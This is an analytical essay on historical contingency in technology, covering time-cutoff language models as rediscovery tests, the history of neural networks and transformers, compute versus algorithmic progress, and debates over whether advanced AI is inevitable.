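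### What would a rediscovery prove?

If a clean model with a cutoff of 1900 produced special relativity, it would show that the written evidence of 1900 was enough for a reasoner of that kind to reach the theory. This would count against the view that the theory needed one particular mind.

The test wouldn't show that a society without Einstein would have found the theory soon. Of Mokyr's three questions about a technique, it addresses only whether someone with the necessary knowledge would propose it, not whether people would have acquired that knowledge or taken up the proposal. Mendel's paper was in print for 34 years before botanists saw its importance. A model trained on everything published by 1880 could explain Mendel's ratios because it would have read his paper, but we would be wrong to conclude that biologists of 1880 were about to explain them too. A model is also trained on far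 more text than a physicist in 1900 had time to read alongside teaching.

These models also don't represent everyone alive at the time. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to one doesn't establish what people then believed. The models were trained on text that somebody published and a library kept. For Talkie and TypewriterLM, that text is also almost entirely in English, while Planck, Einstein and Lorentz published much of their physics in German or Dutch.

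That is one reason we have learned little from failures so far. Another is that the models are weak. On a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, while a small modern model scored 77%. After seeing examples, Talkie can write a few very short programs in Python, a programming language created some sixty years after its training text. In the best case, it turned a program for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is impressive in its way but far from inventing a theory of gravity.

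Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the evidence available in 1900 was sufficient to discover relativity. If it was, a weak model might find the theory 2% of the time and a strong one 80% of the time. If it wasn't, neither would find it. Our estimate should therefore fall only to 49.5% if the weak model fails, but to 17% if the strong one fails.

Stronger models will need more text, and the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But Luo and colleagues expect leaks of later information to get worse as collections grow, and an earlier cutoff always leaves less text to train on.

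With strong enough models, the best design would copy Lenski's. Researchers could train a series of models with cutoffs five years apart, run each one many times on the same problem, and record how often it succeeds. A sudden rise in the success rate between the 1895 and 1900 models would suggest that something published in those years made the discovery more likely, as the mutation before generation 20,000 did for citrate use. Researchers would have to give every model the same amount of text, or the later ones might do better because they were trained on more. They would also have to count every run and fix the rules for judging an answer in advance, so that nobody could pick out a single run because its answer resembled Einstein's.

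## Did today's AI depend on accidents of history?

Large language models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. During training, a computer adjusts the strength of each connection to improve the output. Researchers had the basic idea by the 1950s, but neural networks became the main approach to AI only after 2012. Their success may have depended on a series of lucky events, or it may have required something that nobody could have supplied much sooner. As with the telephone, the answer depends on whether we ask if the technology would have been developed at all, or when, in what order, in what form or by whom.

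### The perceptron dispute

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Navy. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such machines can't do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the machine should output yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. The machine outputs no when both inputs are off only if the threshold is at least zero. It outputs yes when either input is on alone only if each weight is greater than the threshold. Then the two weights together are also greater than the threshold, so the machine wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

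IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* tells the usual story, in which the book set off the first "AI winter", a long loss of funding and interest, and Rosenblatt's death in 1971 held the field back further. If this story is right, a single book and an early death greatly slowed AI's progress.

Historians now doubt much of this. Thomas Haigh shows in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that AI as a whole kept growing. The main American computing society's AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. A general loss of interest in AI therefore can't explain why researchers left neural networks.

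Sociologists who interviewed the participants, well before deep learning succeeded, put more weight on the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that gives a computer explicit rules of logic instead of letting it learn from examples. The proofs covered simple perceptrons and left open what networks with more layers could do. On this account, researchers treated the matter as settled because symbolic AI was becoming the established approach, with most of the money and prestige. Haigh reports that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review.

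A few officials with different tastes could therefore have kept neural networks going. It's less clear that this would have produced deep learning much sooner. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over many researchers in 2012, trained for six days on two graphics chips. Microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, as Sara Hooker notes in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Even on a 1980 computer only a thousand times slower than AlexNet's two chips, the same training would have taken over 16 years.

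### An algorithm that people kept finding

A network with several layers can compute "exclusive or", but someone has to find the right weights. One way is to change a single weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the error shrinks. With a million weights, that takes a million extra runs for each small improvement. *Backpropagation* works backwards from the error through each layer and finds the effect of every weight at once, using roughly as much computation as a few runs.

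Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. These are the dates of the editions Hooker cites, and the two later versions first appeared in 1970 and 1986. The repeated invention makes backpropagation a multiple, which is good evidence that somebody would have found it. The method applies the chain rule from calculus, so anyone who asks how each weight affects the error has a good chance of reaching it.

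The history of backpropagation is weaker evidence about timing. More than twenty years passed between the first version and the one that made the method popular. By 1989 researchers had also combined it with convolutional networks, which check every part of an image for the same small patterns, but neural networks took over two more decades to win general acceptance.

### Chips made for games

Hooker blames much of that delay on the *hardware lottery*, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that can run at the same time. Ordinary processors are good at complicated sequences of instructions, but they lose time moving data to and from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which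 companies developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. In a paper published a year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Engineers tried to build special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and there was no large market to pay for it. Several of the more ambitious machines of the period instead suited LISP and Prolog, the programming languages of symbolic AI. The chips that neural networks needed were eventually developed for video games, which had enough buyers to fund them.

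Computer games helped AI researchers by luck, as the Navy's submarines helped light-water reactors. Someone who looked only at AI couldn't have predicted this, but demand for games didn't depend on a single decision. Essays from the early 1980s already argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism, so people had foreseen the need, though not who would meet it. Google's use of 16,000 cores also shows that there was another route. Without games, deep learning would probably have come later and cost more.

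Hooker, writing in 2020 after neural networks had succeeded, calls the years before that "the lost decades". Other ideas also suited the hardware of their time badly, but nobody writes about their lost decades, and many may have deserved to fail. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, a type of image-recognition network from 2017, are a useful example because they haven't succeeded. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, and nobody knows what they would have achieved on chips designed for them.

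*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware, for instance by writing software for new kinds of chip and so creating a market for them. But companies mostly design chips for methods that already make money, which could lock those methods in. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for today's language models could hold back text diffusion, which starts with noise and refines a whole passage at once.

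Symbolic AI didn't achieve lock-in. It started with most of the money, the programming languages and some of the hardware, but lost out once chips could train large neural networks. Another Haigh column in Communications of the ACM describes a government-funded bubble in the 1980s around expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. After the bubble burst, AI slumped for two decades.

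That is the best reason to think that something like today's AI would have appeared in most histories that had cheap parallel chips. But this conclusion relies on hindsight, because it treats the failure of symbolic AI as final. In 1985, a well-informed observer could reasonably have expected symbolic AI to succeed.

### A few ideas and a great deal of computing power

Nearly all leading language models use the *transformer*, a 2017 design in which each word in a passage can draw directly on other words, however far apart. Before that, many researchers used LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and keep a running memory. If Google's researchers had never thought of the transformer, could LSTMs have taken its place?

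In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) came close to rerunning the choice between LSTMs and transformers. They trained small models of both kinds at a range of sizes and measured how much computing each needed to predict text equally well. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to a typical 2023 computing budget, they estimated that even an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM.

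An LSTM with that compute budget would do only as well as an early transformer with 1/352 of it. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so without transformers, the field's most important design, AI in 2023 would have been only about four years behind.

The four-year figure could be badly wrong, because all of these models had fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM tests used fewer than 10^17 calculations, about 1/100,000 of the 2023 budget, according to a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Thousands of people have also spent years improving transformers, while few have tried to scale up LSTMs. Mamba, a 2023 design that also reads text in order, matched transformers of the same size in tests with up to about three billion parameters. Its designers could learn from the transformer, though, so it isn't a fully independent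 alternative.

The same study asks where progress as a whole came from. An earlier estimate was that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360:

- The transformer contributed 352.
- "Chinchilla" scaling contributed 3.7. This was the finding, in 2022, that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as the size of the model.
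- Everything else they included contributed about 2.6.

Because these gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two ideas make up 88% of the total.

But these two ideas help much more when training uses a lot of computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls such advances compute-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with only 10^16 calculations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might improve efficiency by only a factor of 20. The transformer would have been a modest improvement if nobody had been able to train large models.

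Scale looks even more important in Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute, the total computing used to train a model. Training compute among the top models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. The data begin after transformers had become standard, so they don't capture the gains from the transformer itself, the biggest single idea.

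The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more even split. It estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, while efficiency improves twofold to sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would then account for 47% to 70% of the combined gain. The Epoch AI newsletter post suggests that much of the improvement usually credited to algorithms came from better training data. All these figures largely exclude the reinforcement learning that later taught models to reason through problems, so they may understate the role of ideas since 2024.

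*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the winning ideas may work best at large scale because growing compute led researchers to develop methods of that kind. If chips had stopped improving in 2010, researchers might have found methods that made better use of small computers, and we would now be studying why those methods succeeded.

The details of today's AI therefore look fairly contingent, but its reliance on large trained networks is probably less so. This judgment depends less on people's memories than the history of the perceptron does, because researchers can retrain the old designs. But they still choose what to test already knowing which designs won.

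### Could GPT-4 have come sooner?

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claim that the computing power to train a model at that level became available only around 2020. They use the two-year gap as evidence that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They say they inferred the date from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but they don't show the calculation.

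We can check it roughly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 calculations, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) says the training lasted 90 to 100 days. If OpenAI's chips ran at a third of their top speed for 95 days, their combined top speed would have been about 7.7 × 10^18 calculations per second. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for all the Nvidia AI chips in the world.

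| Start of year | Top speed of all Nvidia AI chips (calculations per second) | Share needed for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.8 × 10^18 | 113% |
| 2019 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 29% |
| 2020 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 12% |
| 2022 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 2% |

So 2020 is a sensible date if "available" means that one company could have gathered about an eighth of the world's supply. If a 2% share is more realistic, the date becomes 2022, which leaves no gap.

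When today's AI arrived also depended on money. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. Few investors would have risked that much at the start of 2020, before GPT-3 had shown what a large language model could do.

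The chips needed to train GPT-4 seem to have been available ten years earlier, at a price that a large company or a government could have paid. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates that the largest training run possible with the graphics cards of 2012 was 10^26 calculations in three months, using 16 million cards that would have cost about $5 billion. GPT-4 needed about a fifth as many calculations. In proportion, that would have taken 3.4 million cards costing about $1 billion, compared with about $400 million for GPT-4's own GPUs. These figures leave out servers, networks and electricity.

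Nobody in 2012 would have known what to do with them, because the transformer wasn't invented until 2017. The 2020 date has a milder version of the same problem, since it assumes the methods of 2022. If methods were becoming 2 to 6 times as efficient each year, someone using those of 2020 would have needed 4 to 36 times as much computing. The 12% in the table would then rise to somewhere between about half of the world's Nvidia chips and four times as many as existed. Barnett and colleagues' estimates, like the AI model's estimates of when inventions became feasible, rely on knowledge that people didn't have at the time.

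The gap could therefore be ten years, two years or nothing, depending on which prerequisites we count. We'd also expect a short gap from any company that trains the largest model it can afford, as OpenAI was doing. So the case only weakly supports a general rule about inventions.

Luck could have moved the arrival of today's AI by several years in either direction. An earlier arrival would have required both the right methods and someone willing to risk a fortune on them. Computer speeds recorded in the 1980s suggest that no plausible budget could have produced it in that decade. The estimate of several years, however, rests on reconstructions by people who already knew which methods had worked.

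### Go before language, and OpenAI before the rest

The first models trained with more than 10^23 calculations were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for playing the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. According to Epoch AI, the next model of similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. GPT-3, which came out the same year, used about 3 × 10^23 calculations. At least one laboratory therefore had nearly enough computing power to train a very large language model when the transformer appeared in 2017.

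DeepMind had good reasons to prefer Go, since the game has a clear winner and a program can produce its own training data by playing against itself. But a laboratory with other interests could have spent the same computing power on text, so it looks as though the order of advances in Go and language could easily have been different. This evidence comes from publication dates and estimates of computing power, and depends little on hindsight. It is harder to know whether anyone in 2017 had reason to think that a language model that large would be worth the cost.

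Other developers soon matched OpenAI's models. Some had built models comparable to GPT-3 within about a year. Rethink Priorities dates the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, to May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 calculations, about half the number used to train GPT-4. The companies that trained them were based in countries including the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia.

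Few of these companies were working independently. They had seen that GPT-3 worked, much as Thomas Hancock had seen Goodyear's rubber before he worked out how to make his own. Even Meena was inspired by OpenAI's earlier models, according to Epoch AI. These companies' success shows that many organisations could build such a model once they knew it was worth building. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that a company's private methods explained little of the performance of the best models, though they mattered much more for small ones.

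If OpenAI had not built large language models, another organization probably would have within a few years. We know much less about who else would have paid for the first one, because everyone who funded one after GPT-3 already knew how GPT-3 had turned out.

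## Does history show that advanced AI is inevitable?

Many organisations were able to build large language models after GPT-3, so it is tempting to conclude that nobody could have prevented today's AI, or can prevent whatever comes next. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, have made one of the boldest arguments of this kind. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will reach the valley floor in the end. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

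1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. Together they form a "tech tree" that people discover but don't design.
2. People everywhere move through this tree in much the same way, because a problem often has only one efficient solution. The evidence is that inventors often make the same thing at the same time, and that isolated societies resemble each other.
3. People can hold back a technology that has good substitutes. If it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, they can delay it but not prevent it.
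4. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such advantages.
5. So people will build it, whatever anyone decides now.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Drago, who wrote a detailed reply called *Technocalvinism*, co-founded a company that builds AI to help people compete with automation, so both sides have a commercial interest in the debate.

### A tree with optional branches

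Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1300, and the first clear record of a telescope dates from 1608. Lenses had to improve in the meantime, which may explain much of the delay. Even so, knowing the prerequisites lets us rule out inventions that can't come yet, but not predict which ones must come next.

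Several technologies can also be feasible to develop at the same time. Drago gives the example of computer security, where nothing in principle forces people to develop better attacks before better defences.

Barnett and colleagues give examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. These cases are good evidence that if one inventor had failed, another would soon have succeeded. But they are famous successes, and duplicates seem to be much rarer in ordinary research.

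Near-simultaneous inventions also don't show that a society had to develop a technology or keep using it. Two supersonic airliners, the Soviet Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde, first flew about two months apart, though Soviet spying means they weren't fully independent. Concorde retired in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

How similar isolated societies look depends heavily on how much detail the description includes. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities built around public squares. Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of the essay, replies that only the Spanish belonged to a seafaring empire. Someone who knew in 1500 that both societies would have cities and armies could not have predicted what happened when they met.

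Drago also points to the Aztecs' lack of carts, arguing that even without draft animals, people could have pushed wheelbarrows and handcarts. Barnett and colleagues could reply that this was only a delay, since Mexico uses wheels today. Drago calls that kind of defence unfalsifiable, because we can always say that a missing technology needed more time.

The claim would be testable if it included a deadline, such as that people develop a useful technology within a century of its becoming straightforward to make. Most of the inventions in Brian Potter's 2026 study took 50 years or less, so they would support this version of the claim. The Aztecs would be a counterexample if Drago is right about handcarts.

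Lichkovski's broader objection is that a few people and moments have enormous effects. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Another officer might have reported an attack, which could have led to nuclear war. Lichkovski thinks that many such moments together should cause possible histories to diverge.

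The best defence of inevitability is that disturbances don't always grow. The stream in the essay, like a marble in a bowl, is meant to reach the bottom from many starting points. A nuclear war in 1983 could have ended AI research, but most people who call a technology inevitable assume that civilisation survives. Petrov's decision is strong evidence that survival was contingent, but weaker evidence that technology would have differed among the histories in which civilisation survived.

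### What competition selects

Competition is a better argument for inevitability than convergence. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism called *military–economic adaptationism*, in which economic and military rivalry limits which technologies and institutions can last. Countries whose methods produce more wealth or power tend to conquer others, outcompete them or inspire them to copy. For example, a ruler who bans factories may lose a war to a neighbour who has them. Eventually most countries use the competitive methods, even if nobody wanted that result.

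Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that when states compete more, leaders are more willing to speed up the adoption of technology because they fear attack or coercion. This fits Dafoe's mechanism, but most of the technology that countries adopt was invented abroad, so the argument applies more directly to how soon countries copy existing technology than to whether anyone invents new technology.

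Dafoe thinks that technology can shape society at one scale while people shape technology at another. Selection has time to work over centuries and across continents, while individual choices matter more within one company over a few years. We should also expect the mechanism to weaken when:

- rivals are few or far away
- the technology's advantage is small or slow to arrive
- rivals agree to limits and can check that everyone keeps to them.

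Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan had little foreign contact and no major wars for over two centuries, and it did little to improve its guns. That restraint ended when competition returned. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began importing and making modern weapons.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. A civilisation that could act deliberately, he argues, could choose which technologies to develop. Barnett and colleagues could reply that coordination would have to improve before advanced AI is developed, and that one developer who refuses to cooperate may be enough to make it fail.

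That reply is stronger when restraint depends on fewer separate decisions. Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of holding back in any year, independently of one another. The chance that all ten hold back is about 60% in a given year, but less than 1% for ten years running. If they all depend instead on a single supplier with the same 95% chance of holding back each year, restraint has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Kulveit's hope is therefore more plausible if countries can control something every developer needs, such as advanced chips, than if it relies on each developer's goodwill.

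### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but didn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

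All three governments were trying to stop the spread of something that already worked, which is different from preventing anyone from building it in the first place. One can also pick counterexamples. China kept silk-making from the Mediterranean through more than five hundred years of trade, although the secret was extremely valuable.

The best example for people who argue that advanced AI is inevitable is nuclear weapons, which have no real substitute. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But in 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Nuclear weapons are good evidence that somebody will build a technology that offers a huge military advantage, but not that everyone who can build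 it will.

AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The table shows the three cases listed as investigated in the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

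| Technology | Estimated value given up | Restraint began |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 or 2006 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964, 1987 or 2011 |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | 1974 |

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts attributes restraint in geoengineering to scientists and environmental groups, whose opposition has held up the necessary experiments. In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. A 1974 US law created ethics boards for medical research.

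If these estimates are even roughly right, people sometimes give up enormous benefits. But the geoengineering figure is for the middle of the century, so the benefits lost to restraint so far are much smaller. The ban on challenge trials is also only partial, since researchers have used them for diseases such as cholera and malaria.

None of the three cases closely resembles AI. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas or coal. Much of the benefit of a faster vaccine goes to the public, not to the company that runs the trial. In Dafoe's terms, competition puts little pressure on anyone to defect. The discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that AI developers can train and deploy a system within a year and may break even a few years later. Nuclear power pays off more slowly, so politicians may find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than for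 strict rules on nuclear power.

Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. This reasonably explains why cloning was easy to give up. But if a generation of restraint is too short to count against inevitability, then full automation could be "inevitable" and still not arrive before the 2050s. Many people who ask whether AI is inevitable want to know about the years before then.

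Drago also objects that the essay's claim narrows as it goes on. At first the claim is that technologies in general appear soon after their prerequisites, but by the end it covers only those that offer overwhelming advantages. Drago suspects, too, that any technology people gave up could be explained away by deciding afterwards that its advantage wasn't overwhelming. To avoid this, Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as overwhelming.

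Drago also objects that people can create substitutes. Fossil fuels long had no good rival, but governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete on cost. Barnett and colleagues could reply that, as their theory predicts, renewables succeeded only once they were cheap. Even so, whether a technology has a substitute may depend on what people chose to fund twenty years earlier.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, points out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that many people once thought some abandoned technologies were inevitable. This is useful evidence about how far to trust such beliefs, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong. Maas and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, while Barnett and colleagues mostly looked for cases where restraint failed. Nobody has listed every technology that offered a large, unmatched advantage and counted how many of them people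 held back.

### Will be built, by when, and with what effect?

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms to argue that full automation beats AI that only assists people. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Likewise, if AI does 90% of an office job and a person has to do the rest, that person can do at most ten times as many jobs, a limit that full automation removes.

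This economic argument is a good reason to expect strong demand for full automation, but it does not rest on history. No past technology could replace human labour in every task, so we have no precedent for what happens when one can.

Drago thinks that AI that assists people could stay competitive with full automation if enough people buy it early, because producers would learn from a large market and improve their products. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, an early lead could matter a great deal, but it would have to come before many customers lost their jobs and spending power. Barnett and colleagues agree that AI will assist workers in the short run, but they and Drago disagree about whether the advantage of full automation is large enough to overcome any early lead.

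People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that this will happen by a certain date, or that it will change society in a particular way. The first claim is fairly strong if civilisation survives and research continues, because the rewards are large and many organisations are trying to build advanced AI.

The case for any particular date is much weaker, because different decisions could have moved the arrival of even today's AI by several years. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who didn't expect a return, that Google chose to publish the transformer, and that few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to succeed.

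Predictions about society need still more evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They use "technological determinism" to mean the view that superintelligence will overcome slow human and organisational change. They say many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics hold this view.

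Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes seven. Instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to seven, and any further gain would have to come from faster testing. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask how trials could change, for instance by replacing some with computer simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies in this sense.

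Competition could weaken these bottlenecks. If a new company with few employees and many AI systems can undercut an old one, the old one has to reorganise or close. That seems more likely in software than in medicine, where a new company still needs a regulator's approval. So the speed of change could differ greatly between industries with the same AI.

How an outcome comes about can matter even if the outcome is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technodeterminist, compares how different countries became independent of Britain. The reply considers the end of the British empire inevitable. But Canada and Australia separated from it gradually, while India's independence came with the displacement of millions of people and hundreds of thousands of deaths. Someone who had predicted only that these countries would become independent would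 have missed what mattered most to the people living through it.

### Disagreements about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are more about how history works than about the technology. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think a transformation is certain, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics accept long-term forecasting but dispute the models others use, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-term forecasts.

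Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions. Can intelligence be non-biological, and could we recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

People on both sides have trusted curves too much. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72%, though he didn't present it as a firm scientific forecast. By the time Fisher and Severini were writing, about 92% of Americans were online.

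Fisher and Severini are right that no experiment can settle how far ahead we should forecast, but they go too far in treating all three questions as beyond scientific proof. We can measure what AI systems do, and when a system can refute a major conjecture, whether we call it intelligent matters less for forecasting. Evidence about computing costs and research productivity also bears on whether progress will speed up. Views of history probably matter most for forecasts several decades ahead, where there is less evidence to correct them.

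### When a forecast helps to make itself true

Predicting that advanced AI is inevitable can make it more likely. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines, because whoever did so first would gain so much. Fisher and Severini add that believing advanced AI is inevitable strengthens this pressure. They write that if it does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to think it was.

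Suppose two companies both prefer that nobody build a dangerous system, but each would rather build it than let the other build it alone. The table gives one company's payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company builds** | 8 | 4 |

If the company thinks its rival has a 20% chance of building, holding back is worth 8 on average and building is worth 7.2, so it holds back. If a persuasive forecast raises that estimate to 40%, holding back is worth 6 and building is worth 6.4, so it builds. If the rival reasons the same way, both build something neither wanted, and the forecast looks correct.

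Beliefs about the rival matter here only because the company prefers joint restraint. If building alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would do better by building whatever its rival did, and the forecast would make no difference. Barnett and colleagues seem to think AI is like this, since they expect full automation to bring enormous benefits. People who think it could be catastrophic are more likely to think beliefs about the rival matter.

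Many scientists supported the American atomic bomb project, for example, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued even though the belief that had helped to start it was mistaken.

Drago asks why anyone would need to recruit for something inevitable, and compares Mechanize to Marx, who predicted a revolution and also wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. Barnett and colleagues have a consistent answer, that recruits can bring full automation forward even if they can't change whether it happens, but this implies that people's choices affect when automation happens.

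A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Kennedy's warning about 15 or 20 nuclear powers was partly an argument for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and the treaty to do so opened for signature in 1968. We can't tell from the smaller number of nuclear powers today whether the warning was wrong or helped limit the spread. Similarly, if advanced AI arrives soon after many powerful people have called it inevitable, that will be only weak evidence that it would have arrived just as soon if they had believed otherwise.

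## How have AI forecasters used historical cases?

People who think advanced AI could arrive with little warning often cite Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, the physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a road in London when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons that strike other nuclei. The AI researcher Stuart Russell retells this in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that advanced AI was centuries away. Russell argues that an expert may call something impossible only hours before someone thinks of a way to do it.

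### Checking the anecdotes

Rutherford's remark was narrower than the story suggests. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the report in The Times, which shows that he was discussing a particular method, firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator. He called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and he was right, since no power station works that way. He then dismissed atomic power more generally. Four days later, *Nature* printed the general warning but not his comments on the proton method.

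Rutherford may not have meant it as a forecast either. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy, and played this down because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes this fear. But *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from 1923, described him as doubting that anyone could tame the atom. This was nine years before the neutron was discovered, so at least some of his doubt was probably sincere.

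Szilard's idea was also a long way from a source of power. He didn't know of an element that would sustain the reaction, and nobody discovered that uranium nuclei could split until the end of 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942, so the gap was nine years if we count to a working machine instead of to the idea, which took perhaps a day. Someone who said in 1933 that atomic power was at least five years away would have been correct.

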